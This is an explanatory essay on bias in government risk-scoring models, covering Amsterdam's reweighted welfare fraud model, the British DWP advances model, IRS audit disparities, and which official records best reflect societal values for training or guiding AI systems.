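The team corrected the model by reweighting its training data. When a model learns, each past case normally counts once. The team made some cases count for more and others for less, so that nationality would no longer predict the label. In this invented example, there are 100 past cases in each group:

| | Cases | Weight for each | Weighted total |
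|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Before weighting, 40 per cent of the Western cases and 60 per cent of the non-Western cases are investigation-worthy. After weighting, the share is 50 per cent in both groups. A model trained without nationality could previously have used something like the number of addresses as a proxy for it, but doing so now improves its predictions much less.

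The correction worked on the old applications. The model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, and internal tests suggested that it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, still says that Smart Check treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics and would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations, although it now marks the system as out of use.

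### The live pilot

In mid-2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. (The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the register.) This time a flag could lead to an investigation, but an employee first checked whether the application deserved one, and another employee made the final decision.

The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it increased them. It was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that needed investigating. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch people were more likely than others to be. The original model had favoured both groups.

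Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold for flagging applicants was too low, which explains part of the failure. One would expect this when half the training cases were suspicious, and a higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. The new bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, or about 22 per cent more women. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would appear in roughly one pilot in six. Chance would be a much less convincing explanation if the model had wrongly flagged twice as many people of each sex. Another possible explanation is that the applicants in 2023 differed from those two years earlier.

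The comparison with caseworkers is also weaker than it sounds. The model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could only compare the model's results with caseworkers' earlier results on other people's applications.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. He said later that he would have found a pilot with such a large bias very difficult to justify. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said more cautiously that the city couldn't be sure the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about another 12 months to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent around €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, on a system it once expected to save €2.4 million a year.

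The caseworkers took over again, and they still had the biases the city had found in them. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

### What reweighting could not reach

Reweighting changed how much the model learned from each old case but left the labels unchanged. If staff had misjudged an application in 2019, the mistake stayed in the data and counted for a little more or less. Reweighting also didn't add people nobody had investigated.

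Reweighting the data also required the team to take a position on why non-Western applicants had a higher share of investigation-worthy cases, although it didn't know the reason. If the difference came from the way staff had chosen or judged these applicants, the new weights brought the data closer to the truth. If the difference was real, perhaps because the forms are harder to fill in for someone who reads little Dutch, the same weights hid it.

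The team corrected for nationality only. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap grew after the reweighting. The city's own analysis hadn't looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned before the pilot that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unequal treatment among them. If the model wrongly flags 20 of 100 migrant women and 10 of 100 migrant men, the rate for migrants is 15 per cent. It would pass a comparison with Dutch applicants wrongly flagged at the same rate, even though it wrongly flags migrant women twice as often as migrant men.

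Testing every combination soon becomes impossible because the groups get too small. De Zwart concluded that the city shouldn't score people at all. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, asks why we should expect more of a model than of caseworkers whose biases nobody had tried to correct. Both objections have some force, but Chen's comparison works only if someone measures the caseworkers' biases too, which Amsterdam, unusually, did.

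### Britain's model for advance payments

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for a repayable advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to require everyone to attend an appointment before it paid an advance. After it moved applications online, it received around 100,000 fraudulent requests in 18 months. Since 2021 it has used a model, trained on the outcomes of earlier requests, to identify the requests with the highest risk of fraud.

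A DWP employee reviews each of these requests and decides whether to pay. The employee doesn't see a score and isn't told that the model made the referral. The department also mixes in a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk. This is a strength, because staff can't simply defer to the model, and the department learns something about people it would otherwise have paid without a check.

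DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), its first detailed fairness assessment, covers the year to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred each group and how often staff then refused the advance, which the department counts as a correct referral. The assessment gives only ratios, so the last two columns below assume that the model refers 100 out of every 10,000 requests in each comparison group, and that staff refuse 20 of those:

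| Group, and who it is compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct | Refused, per 10,000 requests | Checked but approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 1 | 1 | 20 | 80 |
| Non-UK nationals, with UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 44 | 183 |
| Aged 16 to 24, with 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 40 | 127 |
| Aged 55 to 65, with 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 32 | 248 |
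| Couples, with single people | 0.83 | 0.24 | 4 | 79 |
| People reporting an illness, with others | 0.37 | 0.55 | 4 | 33 |

The results are bad for people aged 55 to 65. The model refers them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals are correct much less often. The results for nationality are less clear. Referrals of foreigners and British citizens are about equally likely to be correct, so the model is fair on Amsterdam's fourth measure. But it is far from fair on the measure Amsterdam chose, because more than twice as many foreigners with legitimate requests are checked. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* says that both older claimants and non-UK nationals were "over referred".

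By the department's own test, a result is good if both ratios point in the same direction, so that a group the model refers less often also has fewer correct referrals. Couples pass this test, but under the assumptions in the table, staff check about 21 couples for each one they refuse, compared with 5 single people for each one refused, so the test isn't very demanding.

The model apparently doesn't use nationality, so removing it from the inputs wouldn't help. IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), from the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, reports that confidential information from the department showed neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor in the model. The watchdog took no further action. The gap must then come from other details that differ between British and foreign claimants, much as it did in Amsterdam.

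The assessment covers only one characteristic protected by equality law, age, because too few of the people referred had answered the department's questions about the others. An earlier internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Amnesty International says the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (quoted in Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

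The department concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination and decided to keep and retrain the model. It pointed out that legitimate claimants the model refers usually wait only one extra day. That is a much lighter burden than a home visit in Rotterdam, though a day can matter to someone who needs an advance to buy food.

### How well the British model works

DWP says its model is 2.9 times as good at finding fraudulent requests as a random sample. Its description of that sample is confusing, because it says that the sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". Let h be the share of high-risk requests that turn out to be fraudulent, and l the share of low-risk ones. If half the sample were high-risk, the model's advantage would be

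h ÷ ((h + l) / 2) = 2h / (h + l)

which can never be more than 2. To get 2.9, the department must have taken the same fraction of each kind of request or adjusted the result to represent all requests. Either would be a sensible method, but readers shouldn't have to work it out.

In its assessment, the department credits the model with helping to cut advances fraud by more than half. But Schofield (2025), the department's most senior civil servant, says in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused. The department paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25 alone. Schofield attributes the fall in fraud to the department's controls as a whole. He also says that the department has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure how many requests are fraudulent,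 so it infers the total value of fraudulent advances from its wider fraud statistics, at between nothing and £60 million a year. The model could therefore be working well and still save little, because there may be little fraud to find.

Trendall asked whether the savings had exceeded the cost of the system, and the department didn't say. In its transparency record for the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department withholds the sources, quantity and representativeness of the training data because it says publishing them might help fraudsters. Withholding them may prevent that, but it also prevents outsiders from examining how the past cases were chosen, which mattered a great deal in Rotterdam.

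### From advances to the whole of Universal Credit

In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the results varied by protected characteristic. The department answered that it doesn't use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave no figures. The answer can be reconciled with the advances model, which refers requests to an employee for review before payment, but an MP who relied on it might not learn that the model exists.

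The following month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose existing claims for Targeted Case Reviews, and that staff would make all the decisions. This model could affect many more people than the advances model does. About 6,000 staff work on these reviews, and they found that 20 per cent of the claims they examined in 2024–25 were incorrect, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

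A label taken from those reviews would need careful handling. According to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, a claim at risk of being incorrect may involve fraud, or a mistake that gives the claimant too much or too little. If the department trained a model to find all incorrect claims, the model would learn to find people the state owes money to as well as people who owe it money, which might be a good thing. If the department trained it to find only overpayments, it would not learn to find underpayments.

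### Scores, random checks and tips

Agencies can reasonably argue for scoring people on the grounds that the alternatives also harm the innocent. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every applicant's home. The DWP argues that going back to checking everyone's evidence before paying an advance would burden all legitimate claimants to catch a few fraudsters.

Random checks are fairer in one sense, because everyone has the same chance of being checked, but most of the people checked have done nothing wrong. In Rotterdam's random sample, this was true of 79 out of 100 people. The city's own evaluation found its model 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. If that means that 31.5 per cent of the people it selected had broken a rule, finding 100 breaches would take about 317 investigations instead of 476, and 159 fewer innocent people would be investigated. Even a poor model can therefore spare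 some people an investigation, since an expert who reviewed this one for Lighthouse Reports called it "essentially random guessing". Rotterdam also argued that finding a mistake early is kinder, because the debt has less time to grow.

Fraud tips depend on which people have neighbours who suspect them, and a neighbour's motives are harder to inspect than a model with 15 documented inputs. In 1984 a Dutch welfare office cut off Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, after a neighbour who worked there had secretly noted visits from a male friend. She took the office to court and won.

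This argument holds only if the agency uses the score to investigate fewer people, and Amsterdam's pilot led to more investigations. It also depends on the people at the top of the list having done something the public would want the agency to detect. If many of them only made mistakes on a form, a more accurate model will find more people who made such mistakes.

De Zwart asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to look for people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. A city couldn't train such an algorithm on its fraud investigations, because people who haven't applied have no claims to investigate.

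## Which state records carry a better signal, and can the others be corrected?

Random investigations gave Rotterdam a more accurate estimate of how many welfare recipients break the rules than its model's training data did, but the city couldn't use them to determine whether an unreported €60 cleaning job deserves a penalty.

Making a record more accurate about what people did is a different repair from making it more informative about what officials ought to do. Neither the urn correction for police patrols nor Amsterdam's reweighting does the second. An agency could get every fact right and still learn nothing about values, as American tax audits show unusually clearly.

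### Auditing people at random

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, chooses most audits because something about a return looks wrong. It also audits a random sample through its National Research Program, in which examiners check returns almost line by line. Some kinds of taxpayer are more likely to be sampled, but the IRS knows the odds and can adjust for them.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, combined about 72,000 of these random audits with 780,000 ordinary ones to find out whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others, and why. The agency doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated each person's probability of being Black from their name and neighbourhood.

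The simplest way to use such probabilities is to count each return partly towards each group, but this understates any gap in audit rates. Suppose 100 people each have a 0.5 probability of being Black, and 50 of them are. If the IRS audits 4 of those 50 and 1 of the other 50, the true audit rates are 8 and 2 per cent, but the weighted estimate is 5 per cent for both groups. Elzayn and colleagues also used a regression that tends to overstate the gap, and checked the direction of both errors against voter records that include race. The true figure should lie between the two estimates, which imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

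Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports workers on low and middle incomes. The credit is refundable, so the government pays it even to people who owe no tax, and its size depends partly on how many children live with the claimant. By the lower estimate, 3.00 per cent of Black claimants were audited, compared with 1.04 per cent of other claimants.

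Perhaps Black claimants underpaid more. Ordinary audits can't settle this, because they show nothing about the people whom the IRS left alone. The random audits supply the missing figure. Within each racial group,

P(audit | amount) = P(amount | audited) × P(audit) ÷ P(amount)

where "amount" means that someone underpaid by a certain sum. Suppose the IRS audits 3 per cent of a group, and 20 per cent of those audited underpaid by about $5,000. If random audits show that 10 per cent of the whole group underpaid by that much, such a person's chance of an audit is 0.20 × 0.03 ÷ 0.10, or 6 per cent. When Elzayn and colleagues did this calculation with the real data, Black claimants had a higher audit rate than others at every level of underpayment.

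### True facts, opposite results

To find out why, they treated the randomly audited claimants as a small population whose true tax bills they knew. They ranked these returns in several ways and simulated auditing from the top of each list until they reached 1.45 per cent, the rate at which the IRS audits claimants. Some rankings targeted all unpaid tax. Others targeted only overclaimed refundable credits, which public documents describe as the target of the agency's main programme for selecting these audits.

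| How the simulation chose claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS practice, for comparison | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, as predicted by a model | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, using the true amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Most unpaid tax, as predicted by a model | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Most unpaid tax, using the true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% |

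With the true amounts, there are no prediction errors, and everyone on either list did underpay. Yet Black claimants are about twice as likely as others to be audited under one target and less than half as likely under the other. Even perfect data would give the agency no reason to prefer one list, because both would be accurate.

The mistakes a model finds depend on the target it is trained to predict. Among Black claimants, 26.6 per cent had claimed a child they weren't entitled to claim, compared with 16.3 per cent of other claimants. But the largest unpaid sums came from people who had hidden so much business income that they looked poor enough for the credit, and these people were less likely to be Black.

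Part of the gap came from missing or incorrect information. The gap was nearly 2 percentage points in actual practice, but about 1 point when the simulation targeted the true overclaims. The IRS uses birth records to check whether claimants are related to the children they claim, and the father's details are missing more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers. The agency can fill in some of those details, but even with better birth records it would still have to decide which mistakes to pursue.

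Elzayn and colleagues call the choice of target a policy decision and note that Congress doesn't require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits. But the choice has some political authority behind it. In 1997, House Republicans and the Clinton administration agreed to preserve funding for the credit in return for stricter enforcement. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) adds that Congress and government auditors later pressed the agency to examine more claimants.

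The committee also gives a less principled explanation. As the agency's budget shrank, it lost more of the senior staff who handled complicated audits than of the staff who handled simpler ones. Cost also favors simpler audits, because auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs an average of $369.70, compared with $23.09 for other claimants. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, reported that some of the risk scores vary by sex and had not changed since 2001. The audit files therefore aren't good evidence that Americans mind a wrongly claimed child more than hidden profits, because they reflect staff shortages, cheap postal audits and old software as well as a political bargain.

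The higher cost of audits doesn't by itself justify keeping the old target. Switching to total unpaid tax would raise the share of audited claimants with substantial business income from 3 to 93 per cent, which implies that the average audit would cost about $345 instead of $33. But in the simulations that used predictions, the average underpayment found rose from $5,952 to $10,164. The agency would probably have to audit fewer claimants at first, because it has a limited number of trained examiners.

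### What the agency changed

In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, the IRS (2023) accepted the study's general findings, which its own research had confirmed. It promised substantially fewer postal audits focused on refundable credits. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and it was starting to test two other ways of selecting claimants to audit.

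*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reports that the IRS then introduced a new scoring model and worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing details about parents. The IRS also ran two pilots. One used machine learning to look for mistakes in credit claims. The other looked at business expenses, following up on the finding that larger and more complex cases would bring in more money while narrowing the racial gap.

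In May 2025 the agency still had no results from these efforts, and TIGTA criticised it for not setting a measurable goal for reducing the gap. Managers said they would compare future results with the disparities already reported, and that they wanted to select people "based solely on the taxpayers' noncompliance risk". That criterion doesn't settle whether to audit someone who overclaims a credit or someone who hides business income, because both have failed to comply.

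### The price of a random check

Random audits fall on people who have given no cause for suspicion. *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024), by the IRS's internal watchdog, the Taxpayer Advocate Service, describes these taxpayers as "guinea pigs" who may have to pay an adviser, find old documents and worry for months so that the agency can do its job better. After witnesses made similar complaints at a congressional hearing in 1995, the IRS was pressed to end its earlier programme of random audits.

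Ending the random audits still left a burden on taxpayers. Without new data from them, the agency couldn't update the formulas it used to choose ordinary audits, so it probably audited more people who had paid correctly and collected less money. It revived the programme about ten years later. The Taxpayer Advocate Service now wants the government to compensate people whose random audits find nothing wrong, and to consider waiving any tax the audits uncover unless there was fraud. A waiver might also improve the data, because people may be more open with an examiner if they won't have to pay the tax the audit uncovers.

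Random checks also have an opportunity cost, because a tax examiner working through a random sample could be auditing more profitable returns. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) report in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* that an extra dollar spent auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for the lower half.

The sample doesn't have to be enormous. If 20 per cent of people have broken a rule, 1,000 random checks will usually estimate that share to within 2.5 percentage points. For a group that makes up a tenth of the sample, the margin grows to about 8 points, so comparing small groups takes many more checks. The agency also has to know each person's chance of selection. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the IRS had piloted an AI method of selecting taxpayers for audit without documenting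 key parts of it. If a method like that chose the research sample, analysts would need those details to know what the results represented.

Random checks work best when the fact exists before anyone looks for it, as unpaid tax does. For bail, a random check would mean releasing defendants at random, which is much harder to justify than sending a tax letter to someone chosen at random. A child protection agency could investigate a few randomly chosen calls that it would normally turn away, but this would send investigators to families its own staff had decided to leave alone.

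### Learning from officials only where they agree

Whether a family's situation justified a visit is partly a judgement, so even a perfect check of the facts can't settle it. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) propose learning such judgements from past decisions, but only where nearly all the officials would have decided the same way. In other cases, the model learns from the recorded outcome, such as a child's removal from home.

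Usually only one official decides each case, so there are no votes to count. Their method estimates agreement indirectly:

1. Train a model to predict officials' decisions from the files, and keep the cases where it gives one decision a probability of at least 95 per cent.
2. Calculate how much each of these predictions would move if one official's past cases counted slightly more. Discard the case if the prediction depends mainly on one or a few officials.
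3. Train a final model, using the official's decision as the label in the cases that remain and the recorded outcome everywhere else.

The check on individual officials matters because staff don't receive a random mix of cases. Suppose one screener works every night shift and always sends an investigator when a caller mentions drinking. A model could predict those decisions confidently, but it would have learned one person's habit.

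If the model is well calibrated, a confident prediction is good evidence that officials agree, because they made the same decision in about 95 of every 100 such cases. Uncertain predictions aren't evidence that officials disagree, since a better model might have found the pattern. The method therefore supports no conclusion about those cases.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested it on 46,544 calls to Allegheny County's child protection hotline between 2010 and 2014, before the county had its screening tool. They trained one model to predict removal from home within two years, one to predict screeners' decisions, and one on the combined labels. They checked each model against two outcomes not used in training: whether an investigator substantiated the allegation, and whether the county offered the family services.

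The model trained on removals was poor at identifying families who later received services or a substantiated finding. The model trained on screeners' decisions identified those families much better but predicted removals much worse. The combined model predicted services and findings considerably better than the removal model did, and predicted removals about as well. It therefore addresses a weakness of the county's tool, which predicts only removals.

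However, the test can't show that the screeners were right. Substantiation and services are also agency decisions, and the developers of the county's tool had rejected substantiation as a label. The researchers could check outcomes only for calls that staff had investigated. They did find that the county's staff shared a broader idea of risk than removal alone, and that a model can learn it.

### When everyone shares the mistake

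Experts can agree because they share a bias. To see how much this would matter, De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated 20 staff members deciding which emergency patients should have priority. The figures below give the chance that a model gives a higher score to a patient who needs priority than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the simulated staff do | Model trained on outcomes only | Model trained on combined labels |
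|---|---|---|
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All of them turn away 80 per cent of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| All of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method works despite severe bias as long as staff accept some women, because decisions about women are then too unpredictable to count as agreement. If every member of staff rejects every woman, their decisions do count as agreement, and the model learns their prejudice as if it were expertise.

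De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that past decisions alone can't show whether a consistent judgement is correct. They suggest treating large changes in how often the model selects each group as a warning sign. In Allegheny County, 48.8 per cent of the calls in the top quarter of the removal model's scores involved a Black child, and with the combined labels this rose only to 50 per cent. The small increase is reassuring about the change in labels, but it doesn't show that the original labels were unbiased, because the removals could reflect the same bias as the screeners' decisions.

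Agreement can also come from a rule, such as Harris County's old price list for bail, which a model trained with this method would have learned. The method would find the same near-perfect agreement if a statute required staff to investigate every call of a certain kind, so someone would still have to find out where the rule came from.

The method also relies most on officials' decisions where nobody can check them. If screeners always turn away a certain kind of call, the county never learns what happened to those children, and the combined label repeats the screeners' decision. Investigating a few of these calls at random would show whether the screeners were right about the danger, but not how much danger should justify a visit.

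### Six kinds of record

A pattern's origin is easier to trace in some records than in others. Records also differ in the features that made state data look like a promising source of values, namely public authority, reasons and the chance to object:

| Record | Who authorised it | Does it give reasons? | Can the affected person contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Sometimes, in the text or in debates | By voting and lobbying, and sometimes in court |
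| Reasoned appeal ruling | A court or tribunal, under a statute | Yes | Yes, usually before the ruling and sometimes by a further appeal |
| Overturned decision | An official, whose decision a reviewer then rejected | Usually, for the reversal | Someone already has, successfully |
| Case note | An agency, in general terms | Often, in the official's own words | Seldom, unless a dispute brings it to light |
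| Routine decision | An agency, using powers a legislature gave it | Often only a code | Usually, though few people do |
| Enforcement count | Nobody, as a total | No | Only the individual decisions behind it |

Statutes have the clearest authority, but circumstances can change after a legislature passes them. A married person can claim a stepchild for the Earned Income Tax Credit, while someone living with an unmarried partner can't claim the partner's child, even if they help support that child. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity points out that marriage has become less common, especially in lower-income families, and that this rule is more likely to disadvantage Black taxpayers. An auditor may be right that a taxpayer broke the rule, and Congress authorised it, but many people might still reject the rule on reflection.

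A reasoned appeal ruling is probably the best record for learning how a norm applies, because someone argued against the decision and the judge had to respond. Overturned decisions are also useful, since they show what a legal system regards as a mistake. An agency that replaces the old entry with the corrected one deletes that example, so it would do better to keep both, along with the reason for the change.

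Appeals also correct errors more often for some people than for others. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 100 people who have lawyers and 100 who don't. If 40 people with lawyers and 10 without appeal, and all of them win, the files will still contain 60 wrongful refusals of people with lawyers and 90 of people without. A model trained on the corrected files would learn from all 150 as if they were correct.

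Case notes can contain moral reasoning that the coded data leave out. In Houston, for example, the files explained rulings that had looked inexplicable. Notes can also contain remarks like the Rotterdam caseworker's comments on a woman's clothes or make-up. No judge has tested either kind of statement, so notes are better for suggesting which values might have influenced a decision than for establishing that they did.

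A routine decision may involve no judgement. The IRS conducts 94 per cent of its audits of credit claimants by post, and if someone doesn't reply in time, it generally disallows the claim. Elzayn and colleagues point out that a person who doesn't reply may still have been eligible. Claimants have a right to appeal, but someone who didn't understand the first letter may not manage that either.

Routine decisions also depend on budgets. Suppose an office helps urgent cases first. It has 100 urgent cases, 80 from the north of a city and 20 from the south, and 100 less urgent cases, 20 from the north and 80 from the south. If it can't help all the less urgent cases, it chooses among them at random.

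| People the office can afford to help | Northerners helped | Southerners helped | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 150 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 80% | 20% | 4 |

The office hasn't changed its priorities, but someone who saw only the results might think it had turned against the south. Moon and Guha (2026) prove in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* that under a strict ranking like this one, the ratio between groups can grow without limit as money runs out. The written ranking would be much better evidence of the office's values than any one year's results.

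Enforcement counts are the weakest evidence of societal values. Audit revenue fell by 35 per cent in fiscal 2025, when the IRS also cut its enforcement and collection staff by 27 per cent, according to Alabama Public Radio's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* reports that the agency opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in the previous year. The drop in audits reflects a political decision to cut staff, but it is very weak evidence that Americans became more relaxed about tax evasion. It also makes the effect of the agency's racial equity reforms harder to judge, since the number of Black claimants audited could fall just because there are fewer auditors.

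### Rulings and notes in language models

Language models can work with rulings and case notes without reducing them to codes. Kolt and colleagues describe research on building collections of earlier decisions to guide AI systems in new cases. They also suggest giving systems regularly updated databases of each jurisdiction's law, partly so the systems can work out which rules apply where.

An AI system that looks up records is easier to correct than one trained on them. If a higher court overturns a ruling, a librarian can mark it as overturned the same day, while a model trained on the ruling may continue to reflect it. A system that cites the ruling it used also gives the affected person something to dispute, although the cited ruling may not have determined the answer.

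Case notes need more care, because a model trained on them could learn which families caseworkers describe sympathetically as well as what happened to those families. It might also summarise a caseworker's suspicion as fact. An agency could test for unequal treatment by changing a person's sex or nationality in otherwise identical notes and comparing the summaries, much as journalists did with Rotterdam's fraud scores. The test would not show which summary was fair.

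### Asking people about the pattern

The agency's files can't show whether people would endorse a pattern on reflection, so someone has to ask them. Kolt and colleagues mention projects that take principles for AI systems from public deliberation. A panel of citizens could also consider a much narrower question, such as whom the IRS should audit.

The panel would need to know who would be audited under each choice, how much unpaid tax the examiners would find and what the work would cost. It could also consider whether the low cost of postal audits justifies concentrating on people with little money. Opinions about tax can change when people receive more information, which makes a quick survey less reliable and is a good reason to let a panel question officials and hear from people who have been audited.

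Surveys are still better for measuring how widely people hold a view. The vote of a panel of 100 randomly chosen people could easily differ by 10 percentage points from the vote of the whole population. Surveys can also show differences of degree. In Mexico, a survey found that most of residents' priorities ran in the same direction as those in the poverty score, but that residents gave education far less weight. An agency could use the panel to find out which reasons people still accept after discussion, then ask a larger sample about those.

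The right response to a panel's objection depends on the record. If the panel objects to a risk score that varies by sex and has stayed the same since 2001, the agency can probably just remove it. If the panel objects to the rule about an unmarried partner's child, officials can report the objection to Congress, which has the authority to change the rule. A developer who quietly trained a model to ignore the rule would let a panel of 100 people overrule a statute.
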